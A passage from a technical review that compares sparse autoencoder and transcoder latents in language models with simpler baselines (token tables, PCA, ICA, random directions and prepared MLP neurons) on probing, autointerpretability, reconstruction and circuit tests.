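With the table in place, fewer than 5% of the learned latents responded to any single token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each SAE, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a complexity scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs, and the latents were also more consistent. They call these results preliminary because the sample was small. The learned latents included one for health hazards and one for commas inside parentheses. The SAEs with tables also had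 more latents that never activated, between 10% and 50% in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2.

A reader of the post objected that the comparison was unfair because the table adds 50,257 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000. The reply was that a tokenized SAE with 8 latents per dimension had a lower error than an ordinary SAE with 64. Those two are close in size, since the tokenized SAE has 56,401 vectors (6,144 latents plus the table) and the ordinary one has 49,152. But the ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster when training stopped, so the objection isn't fully answered.

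### How common are token latents?

Later estimates vary widely with the definition. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) required one complete word to account for at least 60% of a latent's 20 strongest activations, and the second-strongest activation to be at least 30% weaker than the strongest. Only 364 latents in GPT-2 small passed, 91% of them in the first layer. The paper reports this as 1.48%, but it calculates that percentage from the width of a single layer, and the share of all 294,912 latents is 0.12%. The second requirement may exclude latents that respond equally strongly every time their token occurs, so the count looks like a low estimate.

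*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for "reasoning" latents. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens. A short word list could account for much of what these latents do, even if they are described as reasoning features. Heap and colleagues measure the same tendency with the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens.

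A latent that tracks one token can still carry information that the network uses. Cho and colleagues deleted latents whose directions lined up with a single token's embedding, and in 178 of 208 layers this significantly lowered the model's score for that token. But anyone could write down a token table without studying the network's computation, so the table can't support a claim to have found more than token identity.

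Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, built a stronger baseline related to the token table. They grouped tokens by the signs of their entries in Gemma 3-4B's unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into next-token scores. This gave 16,000 groups without any text or training. A group's activation is the share of its selected coordinates whose signs match the expected pattern. On four sparse probing datasets, the best single group reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the best single latent of a trained SAE with 16,384 latents. With 50 groups or 50 latents, both methods reached about 94.5%.

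This baseline captures some context because it uses activations from running text, and it relies on a matrix that the network learned. It still shows that an SAE's high probing accuracy with 50 latents is weak evidence that the SAE learned the right directions, at least on tasks like these.

A simple way to account for the token table is to measure explained variance relative to the table instead of the mean. In a made-up example where the table explains 0.60 of the variance and an SAE explains 0.85, the SAE explains (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, of the variance the table leaves unexplained. An SAE that only memorized tokens would score 0.

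### Winning by picking the best latent

A large dictionary has an advantage in sparse probing even if none of its latents means anything. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, the test ranks all the latents by how informative each is about the label and uses the top k. With k = 1, the score comes from the best latent out of tens of thousands.

Suppose we have 20 passages, 10 of them French, and every latent is on or off at random. We predict "French" whenever a latent is on. Each latent gets 10 right on average, and its chance of getting at least 19 right is 21 in 1,048,576. Among 73,728 latents, we should expect 1.5 to do this well, and the chance of at least one is 77%, so the best latent would probably look 95% accurate. With only 2,304 latents, the best would typically get 17 right, or 85%. On new passages, both would fall back to 50% on average.

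Picking the best of many random latents raises the score less when there are more examples. With 1,000 passages, the best of 73,728 random latents gets about 57% right, and the best of 2,304 gets about 55%. Nalagatla and colleagues measured this selection effect by choosing sets of 50 tokens at random and finding the coordinate that best separated each set from the rest of the vocabulary. Across 100 random sets, the 95th percentile of the best coordinate's score was 0.63 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance for a single coordinate.

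The remedy is to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects latents on the training split only. The same precaution applies to choosing among whole SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) picks the best method on validation data and reports its test score, because picking the best of many SAEs by test score could make them appear to beat the baselines when they don't.

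Testing on new examples doesn't remove every advantage of having more directions, however. For example, French and other passages might differ by 10 standard deviations along one direction in 2,304 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction. A typical random direction would be almost perpendicular to this one and would classify about 54% of passages correctly. The best of 2,304 random directions would get about 64%. The best of 73,728 would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the French direction and get about 67%, and this accuracy would carry over to new passages. The best direction does carry information about French, but only because there were so many to choose from.

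Korznikov and colleagues argue that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, since some latents will correlate with a concept by chance. When the scores come from new examples, the inflation must come mainly from chance correlations that also hold on those examples. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested single latents from GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes on eight datasets, and found that the relationship between size and accuracy was complex and varied across datasets.

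### Two costs to report with L0

The table compares the trivial decompositions with the SAE from the worked example, for Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens.

| Decomposition | L0 | Vectors in the dictionary | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Token table | 1 | About 256,000 | Whatever varies between occurrences of a token |
| One latent per activation | 1 | 500 million | 0 on stored tokens, much more on new ones |
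| SAE | 160 | 73,728 | 0.148 |
| Identity | 2,304 | 2,304 | 0 |

By L0 alone, the SAE scores worse than every other decomposition here except the identity. If error is also counted, the mean is ruled out, but one latent per activation still scores best on stored tokens. Counting dictionary size instead of error rules out one latent per activation and leaves the mean with the best score. L0 should therefore be reported with both dictionary size and error, with the error measured on new text and relative to the mean. Even then, the token table can remain a legitimate competitor. It has a lower L0 than the SAE but a larger dictionary, and its error has to be measured.

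## Principal components, independent components and random directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are decades older than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and take much less compute to run. Random directions require no fitting. PCA and ICA both find directions in a layer's activations, so researchers can score their components the same way they score an SAE's latents.

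### What each method optimizes

PCA finds the k directions that rebuild the activations with the least squared error, on the condition that every token uses the same k. The reconstruction is

x̂ = x̄ + (v₁·(x − x̄)) v₁ + … + (vₖ·(x − x̄)) vₖ

where the v's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, ordered by how much variance each captures. No autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder and k hidden units can do better, a result that *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, credits to Baldi and Hornik (1989).

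PCA's objective doesn't favor components that are usually zero, and in practice every component is nonzero on every token. Requiring components to be perpendicular is also a handicap. Suppose a network represents two independent, equally strong properties with directions 60 degrees apart. PCA returns the sum and the difference of the two directions, so each component mixes both properties.

ICA starts by whitening the activations, which means rotating them onto the principal components and rescaling each component to a variance of 1. All directions now have the same variance, so variance can't determine which ones to prefer. ICA chooses the rotation whose coordinates look least like a Gaussian bell curve. One measure of this is excess kurtosis:

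mean of (s − s̄)⁴ / (variance of s)² − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian and large for a coordinate that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. An on-off feature that is active on 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 95, but the sum of 100 such features, if independent and equally strong, has only 0.95. A direction that mixes many sparse features therefore looks almost Gaussian, while one that isolates a single feature has a high excess kurtosis. In the example with the two properties, whitening makes their directions perpendicular, and ICA can then recover both if their activations are far enough from Gaussian. But ICA can't return more components than there are dimensions, so it can't recover all the features if the superposition hypothesis is right.

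A random direction is usually a vector of Gaussian numbers scaled to length 1. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured excess kurtosis along 32,768 random directions per layer in three language models and found that activations along most of them were close to Gaussian. The decoder directions of public SAEs had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. The SAE result is more informative, because ICA searches for high-kurtosis directions, while SAE training has no term for kurtosis.

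Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to length 1 before measuring. Without some normalization, different random directions would mostly measure the same thing. In a layer where one principal component holds 78% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in Gemma-2-2B, about 60% of the variance along a typical random direction comes from that component.

### Equal L0 or equal error

PCA uses the same components for every token, while an SAE can use a different subset of its latents for each one. The table compares them on the worked example for Gemma-2-2B. The PCA columns are calculated by assuming that the variance of the i-th principal component is proportional to 1/i.

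| | SAE | PCA, same L0 | PCA, same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per token | 160 | 160 | 672 |
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.68 | 0.852 |
| Directions in the dictionary | 73,728 | 160 | 672 |

The SAE has much lower error than PCA at equal L0. At equal error, which one is simpler depends on what we count. The SAE has fewer active parts, but PCA has a far smaller dictionary, and under the same assumption the Gaussian code was less than half as long as the SAE's.

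Some of the SAE's lead at equal L0 comes just from using different components on different tokens. The same effect appears in Gaussian noise with equal variance in 2,304 dimensions, which has no structure to find. A fixed set of 160 components explains 6.9% of the variance, while the 160 coordinates largest in magnitude on each vector explain about 35%, though identifying them takes about 833 bits per vector. A fairer baseline at equal L0 is therefore PCA that keeps only the K largest components on each token.

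An SAE's advantage over PCA can reverse at very low error, because PCA with all its components is exact. If a task requires explaining 99% of the variance and the best available SAE explains 95%, only PCA of the two can meet the requirement, however many components it takes.

### The comparisons of 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared an SAE with all of these baselines on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers and 512 dimensions. They scored 150 units per method with OpenAI's simulation score. GPT-4 wrote each description from five passages that strongly activated the unit, and GPT-3.5 predicted activations on five other strongly activating passages and five random ones.

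The SAE's latents scored far higher than the baselines in early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 (counting from 0) ICA was about level with the SAE, and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than the baselines. ICA was the best baseline overall. The residual stream's own coordinates did no better than random directions, as we would expect without a privileged basis. Individual scores varied widely. For example, the first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

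Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the decline with depth may come partly from the scoring. Units in late layers are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 was not given information about that effect.

The comparison gave the SAE an advantage unrelated to its directions. Its encoder has a learned bias, almost always negative, so a latent is active only when the input passes a threshold. This removes much weak, noisy activation. In preliminary experiments on an MLP layer of the same model, giving random directions a negative bias of proportional size and a ReLU did not noticeably improve their scores. Without their bias, the learned latents still scored higher than neurons and random directions on the mixed passages. The threshold therefore doesn't explain the gap, although the latents without it were nearly useless for predicting variation within random passages.

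Cunningham and colleagues ran the control described above on PCA and ICA, keeping only the K largest components on each token, where K was the average L0 of an SAE. The difference in sparsity accounted for at most a small fraction of the SAE's lead. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions also scored about as well as larger ones, so the lead didn't depend on having more directions than PCA.

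How interpretable PCA looks also depends on which components are scored. In the preliminary MLP experiments, roughly the first 30 of 2,048 components were highly interpretable, and the rest were not noticeably more interpretable than neurons. An average over the first 40 would make PCA look much better than an average over all 2,048.

Mixing strongly activating and random passages can also produce a misleading correlation. Suppose a unit alternates between 8 and 10 in passages full of numbers and between 0 and 2 in all others. The description "numerical text" predicts which passages are high but not the variation within them, yet it gets a correlation of 0.97 on an equal mix of both kinds of passage. In an early test on the residual stream, some raw coordinates behaved like this, and their score on the mix matched that of the learned latents, even though the latents scored higher on each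 kind of passage separately. In the published paper, every method scored much lower on random passages alone, but the SAE still scored highest, especially in early layers.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter to the model's behavior, this time on Pythia-410M. The model reads a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran it on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied the values of selected latents into the original run:

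x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here cⱼ is latent j's value in the original run, c̄ⱼ is its value in the Vanessa run, and fⱼ is its direction. The aim is to make the model's predictions match those for Vanessa, as measured by KL divergence.

To reach a given KL divergence, the researchers had to copy fewer SAE latents than principal components, and the total change to the activations was smaller. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity made the difference. The result is evidence about whether the network uses the parts, which autointerpretability scores don't measure. But it comes from one task, and sparser dictionaries also leveled off at a higher KL divergence because they lose more information. Copying all the principal components reproduces the Vanessa run exactly, so PCA does better if we require a close enough match.

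### Latents and neurons in a one-layer model

PCA, ICA and random directions are weak baselines for an MLP layer if its neurons are already meaningful. Bricken and colleagues compared SAE latents directly with neurons, using a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and an SAE with 4,096 latents.

One of the researchers rated units without knowing whether they were neurons or latents. To avoid judging only the strongest activations, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. The ratings covered 412 intervals from 162 units and were based on how specific the explanation was and whether it fit both the examples and the unit's effect on the output. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents. Anything that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

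Automated scoring gave the same result. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on 540 tokens, half of them from passages chosen to cover the unit's range of activations. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge which next tokens a unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

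The next-token test is the strongest of the three as evidence about the network. The SAE learned only from MLP activations and never saw how the model turns them into predictions, so a latent whose effects match its description probably reflects something the model does. (Bricken and colleagues also tried a network with shuffled weights, which a later section takes up.)

However, the comparison was not made at equal error. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction lost 21% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss, while the neurons by definition lose nothing. The team also left out 460 latents that were never or almost never active. The result shows that the typical latent in this model is much easier to describe than the typical neuron, but not that the latents describe the whole layer better, since they omit some of the information in the neurons.

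### SAEBench and a better ICA

SAEBench repeated the comparison on larger models. For its autointerpretability test, Karvonen and colleagues compared Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, with MLP neurons, principal components and residual stream coordinates. The SAEs scored significantly higher than all three.

The size of such a lead is hard to judge from the scores alone. In SAEBench, a language model is shown 14 passages, 10 of them random, and predicts which ones activate the unit. If a latent is inactive on all the random passages, answering "no" every time gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured 0.839 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, so the latents' descriptions add less than the raw score suggests. A principal component is nonzero on almost every passage, so its score also depends on what counts as active.

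SAEs also beat PCA on sparse probing in SAEBench, and their lead grew substantially when the probe used five units instead of one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that take several latents. A simpler possible explanation is that a five-unit probe gains more from choosing among 65,000 latents than among 2,304 components, but the experiment can't separate the two. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, residual stream coordinates reached an accuracy of 0.65, while the Gemma Scope SAE just mentioned reached 0.722 with one latent. These scores shift slightly with the random seed, and a difference has to exceed about 0.035 to be reliable, so this one is probably real, though the coordinates are a weak baseline.

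SAEBench did not include ICA, the strongest baseline in the 2023 comparison. According to Liu and Han, that comparison underestimated ICA because it used a standard, unoptimized implementation that works poorly on language-model activations. When they ran ICA on a million activations from each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the usual procedure converged for only two layers. Scaling each activation to length 1 and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised this to 10. They reduced the number of components for the layers that still failed.

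With these changes, ICA was competitive with public SAEs on SAEBench's sparse probing in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and consistently better than PCA. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B it also beat smaller SAEs, so the large SAEs' performance may depend partly on their size. ICA and PCA both used separate units for the positive and negative sides of each component, which gave the probe up to twice as many units to choose from, though still only about 4,600 for Gemma.

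ICA also did better than SAEs on targeted probe perturbation, a test that deletes the units most associated with one class and checks whether only that class becomes harder to detect. This result is weaker evidence because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that scores on this test can fall as an SAE trains, and advises against using it.

Liu and Han then had experts label 150 randomly chosen ICA components. The experts labeled 127 of them with high confidence, and a second expert fully supported 121 of those labels after testing them on new prompts. This shows that ICA components can be described, but not that they are easier to describe than an SAE's latents, because nobody labeled SAE latents or random directions by the same procedure. The experts could also revise a label repeatedly until it fit, which would probably raise the success rate for any kind of unit.

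Many of the components are also quite simple, with 54 of the 150 mainly tracking individual words. Across all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to activate, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A unit that responds to one word is easy to explain from a few examples, so methods that favor high kurtosis may do well on autointerpretability partly by finding word detectors. A token table would do well for the same reason.

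Liu and Han did not repeat the 2023 autointerpretability comparison, so it is unclear how much of the SAE's early-layer lead would remain against a better ICA. But their probing results make it hard to argue that finding directions of this quality requires a large sparse dictionary.

### Probes on undecomposed activations

Sparse probing limits every method to the same small number of units. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* dropped that restriction for the baselines and tested whether SAEs help someone who only wants an accurate classifier. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, and mainly activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

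The main baseline was logistic regression on the raw activations. It uses the labels to learn one weight per coordinate, and these weights define a single direction. Other baselines included logistic regression on principal components and small neural networks. The SAE probes used logistic regression on up to 128 latents, chosen because their average activations differed most between the two classes.

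When SAE probes were among the options, one had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy, but found no meaningful improvement in any of these cases. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

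SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised the share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the baselines use the whole text too. Most of the apparent gain had come from comparing a whole-text method with a last-token one.

The SAEs did have one notable success. A latent active on ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in a standard grammar dataset, and those labels often turned out to be wrong. On the sentences that seemed mislabeled, a classifier using only this latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because it had less freedom to fit the bad labels. But logistic regression could also be used to find the mislabeled sentences.

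These experiments test whether SAEs are useful for classification, not whether they give a simpler account of the activations. Logistic regression doesn't give an account to compare against, since it only finds one direction for one classification task. A probe on a single latent could score a few points lower than logistic regression and still be much shorter and easier to describe. The SAE probe is also limited to the information that the encoder preserves, while the baseline can use everything in the activations.

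Losing to ordinary probes also doesn't show that the latents are the wrong parts. The researchers point out that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over such probes. Their examination of individual latents is stronger evidence against the claim that the parts are easy to describe. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description left out that the latent responds mainly to English.

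## Raw neurons as a prepared baseline

In the one-layer model of 2023, the typical neuron was much harder to describe than the typical latent. Several later studies found that neurons nearly match learned dictionaries on many tests and beat them on some. The results differ partly because the researchers prepared the neurons differently. Anyone who uses neurons as a baseline has to decide where in the MLP layer to measure, whether to keep every activation or only the largest, and whether to count a neuron's positive and negative activations as one unit or two.

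### Activations and outputs

The baseline could use either an MLP layer's activations right after the nonlinearity or the outputs that the layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 activations and 4,096 output coordinates.

Only the activations have a privileged basis, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also attributes to the nonlinearity. For example, suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become about 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the rotation has changed what the layer computes.

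The output coordinates also hide how sparse the neuron activations are. If only one neuron is active, the output is a multiple of that neuron's output weights, and nearly all 4,096 coordinates are nonzero.

The axes of the residual stream aren't completely arbitrary, though. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit in one language model to the unit in another that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. One possible cause is the Adam optimizer, which adjusts each coordinate separately during training. But a gap of 0.02 gives little reason to treat these coordinates as a strong baseline.

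### Circuits made of neurons

The choice between activations and outputs had a large effect on circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work compared learned features with MLP outputs and concluded that neurons gave much larger circuits than SAEs. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with activations.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs. The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on m, kept the top k as the circuit, and replaced every unit outside it with its average activation. They then computed

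faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

If the full model scores 4, the model with every unit averaged scores 0, and the circuit scores 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is the same formula applied to the model with only the circuit removed. It should be close to 0, since a higher value would mean that units outside the circuit could do the task too.

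Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. Estimated effects also varied more among activations than among other kinds of unit, so a few activations with large effects could account for more of the total.

This removed much of the SAEs' lead but not all of it. The rest depended on the attribution method, which is the procedure for estimating each unit's effect. The usual choice is integrated gradients. It moves a unit from its value on a counterfactual sentence, such as one with "secretary", to its actual value, averages the gradient of m along the way, and multiplies by the total change:

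effect ≈ (v − v′) × (average gradient of m between v′ and v)

Here v is the actual value and v′ is the counterfactual value. The average was over 10 steps, each with its own gradient computation. Arora and colleagues say such estimates are noisy in deep models.

RelP, the alternative, computes a single gradient in a simplified copy of the model that holds attention weights, normalization factors and part of each nonlinearity fixed at their values for the current input. It also corrects for products of two varying quantities. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, crediting each input with its value times its gradient gives a total of 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves these gradients so that the credits add up to 6.

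With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAEs. The model has 458,752 neurons at every token. The final test used the original model, so errors in the simplified copy could make RelP choose the wrong neurons but couldn't inflate their score. RelP helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help those trained on the residual stream. Part of the apparent advantage of SAE latents therefore came from a weakness in how researchers had picked neurons.

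The SAE circuits could also include the SAE's error as a unit if its estimated effect was large enough. That unit contains everything the dictionary missed, whereas neurons leave nothing out. The comparison was therefore fairly generous to the SAEs.

These results concern which units the network uses, but a small circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody can describe. Arora and colleagues looked at descriptions by tracing how a version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50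 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

Still, the 23 neurons were chosen for their descriptions, so we can infer little from them about the other 234. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Keeping only the largest activations

A neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Some researchers therefore describe an MLP layer as a memory, with the input weights as keys and the output weights as values. An SAE's encoder and decoder have the same form, so an SAE benchmark can score neurons without modification. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues did this with SAEBench in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They scored the neurons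 once with all activations and once with only the 10 largest on each token. The table shows the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

| | Autointerpretability | Sparse probing | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 1 |
| 10 largest neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.160 |
| Neurons of a random network | 0.679 | 0.798 | 1 |

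Thresholding closed 86% of the gap between neurons and the SAE on autointerpretability. On layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, it closed 85%, raising the neurons' score from 0.751 to 0.807, compared with 0.817 for the SAE. Some of this gain may be mechanical, because answering "no" is usually correct for a unit that is inactive on most passages.

The same step lowered sparse probing accuracy below that of the random network and discarded 84% of the variance. A paper that took its autointerpretability score from thresholded neurons and its probing score from all neurons would be reporting two different baselines as one. Ye and colleagues also rescaled each activation by the length of the neuron's output weights, so that neurons with large effects wouldn't be underrated, but this made little difference.

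They conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over neurons. Some of the evidence for this is weak. The margins of error on autointerpretability are about ±0.27, too wide to separate the SAE from either neurons or the random network. On RAVEL, every method scored about the same as an edit that does nothing (at least 0.94 on Isolation and about 0.01 or less on Cause), so their agreement there provides very little evidence. The SAE did better at separating correlated properties such as gender and profession (0.170, against 0.041 for all neurons), though Ye and colleagues found this measure highly unstable.

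One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The table shows how many had a recognizable pattern.

| | Surface pattern, such as one word | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| 10 largest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The SAE was no better than neurons here. The transcoder had 27 recognizable units against 14 for neurons, but mostly because of surface patterns, which a token table could also supply. When the annotator tried to guess where units came from, 86% of the guesses for unthresholded neurons were right, compared with 28% for thresholded ones and less for the SAE and transcoder. The annotator recognized the unthresholded neurons by their small and variable activations rather than their concepts. A rater who isn't told the source can therefore still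 recognize raw neurons, which could bias a human comparison that doesn't threshold them.

### Splitting neurons by sign

The MLP layers of most recent open models are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = σ(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

Here x is the layer's input, and w_gate and w_up are the neuron's two sets of input weights. σ(g) is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. A strong activation therefore usually requires a positive g, but it can be positive or negative because u can have either sign.

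Shabalin and Piotrowski worked out which inputs produce each sign. For large g, the activation is about g × u, and its gradient with respect to the input is

u × w_gate + g × w_up

If g and u are similar in size, this points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a neuron's positive and negative activations depend on largely unrelated properties of the input. They also have opposite effects, since the layer adds the neuron's output weights in one case and subtracts them in the other. If both signs are treated as one unit, the neuron will look polysemantic even if each sign has a single meaning.

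Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, which makes 20,480 per layer in Gemma 3 4B. On each token, they keep the k largest (usually 32, 64 or 128). A fixed cutoff would work less well because activations grow with depth, about tenfold in Qwen 3.

With this preparation, neurons did better than learned dictionaries on sparse probing. Across the 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the best single neuron had a higher average score than the best single latent in all nine pairs of a model and a dictionary. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons averaged 0.877 and latents 0.849, where 0.5 is chance, and neurons were clearly ahead on 70 tasks and behind on 18. The researchers chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which inflates both averages. But the dictionaries generally had many more units to choose from, so selection is unlikely to explain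 the neurons' lead.

### Replacing the layer

Neurons also need preparation before they can replace the layer they come from. On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the largest activations badly damaged the model's predictions and left more than 100% of the output's variance unexplained, which is worse than always guessing the average. This is probably because Gemma 3 normalizes the output of each MLP layer, so removing most of the neurons changes the scale of what remains.

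The small trained correction mentioned earlier repairs this. If y is the layer's output with only the largest neurons kept, the corrected output is

ŷ = W y + b

where W starts as the identity, so that at first the map changes nothing. For Gemma 3 4B, W has about 6.6 million weights per layer. A transcoder with 262,144 latents has about 1.3 billion.

As in the earlier result, KL divergence was lower than the transcoders' across models, but unexplained variance was higher. Letting the correction also use the layer's input and adding a term for each neuron reduced the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior.

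However, the training favored the neurons on KL divergence. The researchers trained the neurons' map to reduce both reconstruction error and KL divergence, while the usual transcoder objective has no KL term. Giving each transcoder the same kind of map and the same training would show how much of the neurons' lead on KL divergence comes from this difference. The transcoders' lead on reconstruction is harder to explain away, since training the map on reconstruction didn't eliminate it.

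### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that circuits built from transcoder latents and circuits built from neurons often contained nearly the same units. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. This is far above chance, since in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions, the best match between a random direction and 20,480 others would have a cosine of about 0.08. In most transcoders, the neuron features also form a distinct cluster, so the cutoff isn't entirely arbitrary.

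The table shows how common they are two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, with a cutoff of 0.6 and public transcoders of the same width.

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for most of the activations, because they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. Their share of activations, averaged over the later half of each model with a cutoff of 0.7, ranged from 14% to 59% across 13 public transcoders.

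The difference between the two columns helps explain an apparent conflict with Ye and colleagues, who found that only 3.2% of a transcoder's latents closely matched a neuron and 66% matched none. They used a stricter cutoff of 0.9 for a close match and looked only at decoder directions, but they also counted every latent equally. Autointerpretability scores that average over randomly chosen latents usually do the same. Most latents in such a sample are therefore rarely active, and the score may be a poor measure of the latents that are active most often.

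Neuron features also behave like their neurons. The neuron's activation predicts almost perfectly whether the latent is active, with a median score of at least 0.977 (chance is 0.5), but the latent is active only about a third as often as the neuron. In these cases the transcoder has done something close to thresholding the neuron's activation, which doesn't require a learned dictionary.

### Do the other latents match the layer?

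One test uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output of the layer changes when each input changes slightly. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum, over its active latents, of the decoder direction times the encoder direction:

J = d₁e₁ᵀ + d₂e₂ᵀ + …

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine between this matrix and the real layer's Jacobian, treating each as one long vector. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. In late layers, the same number of raw neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder.

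A latent with a low score isn't necessarily spurious, because the Jacobian also covers changes in the input that may never occur in real text. Suppose, as an illustration that isn't from the paper, that n neurons with perpendicular directions are always equally active together, and a single latent replaces them all. The latent can reproduce their output exactly, but the cosine between the two Jacobians is only 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.1 for a hundred. The score of 0.05 is therefore better evidence against latents that combine a few neurons than against latents that combine many.

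A second test is to train the transcoder twice, changing only the random starting weights, and look for latents that appear both times. SAEs often fail this test, as a later section describes. The counts below are for transcoders with 64 active latents per token, trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Latents in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
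| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

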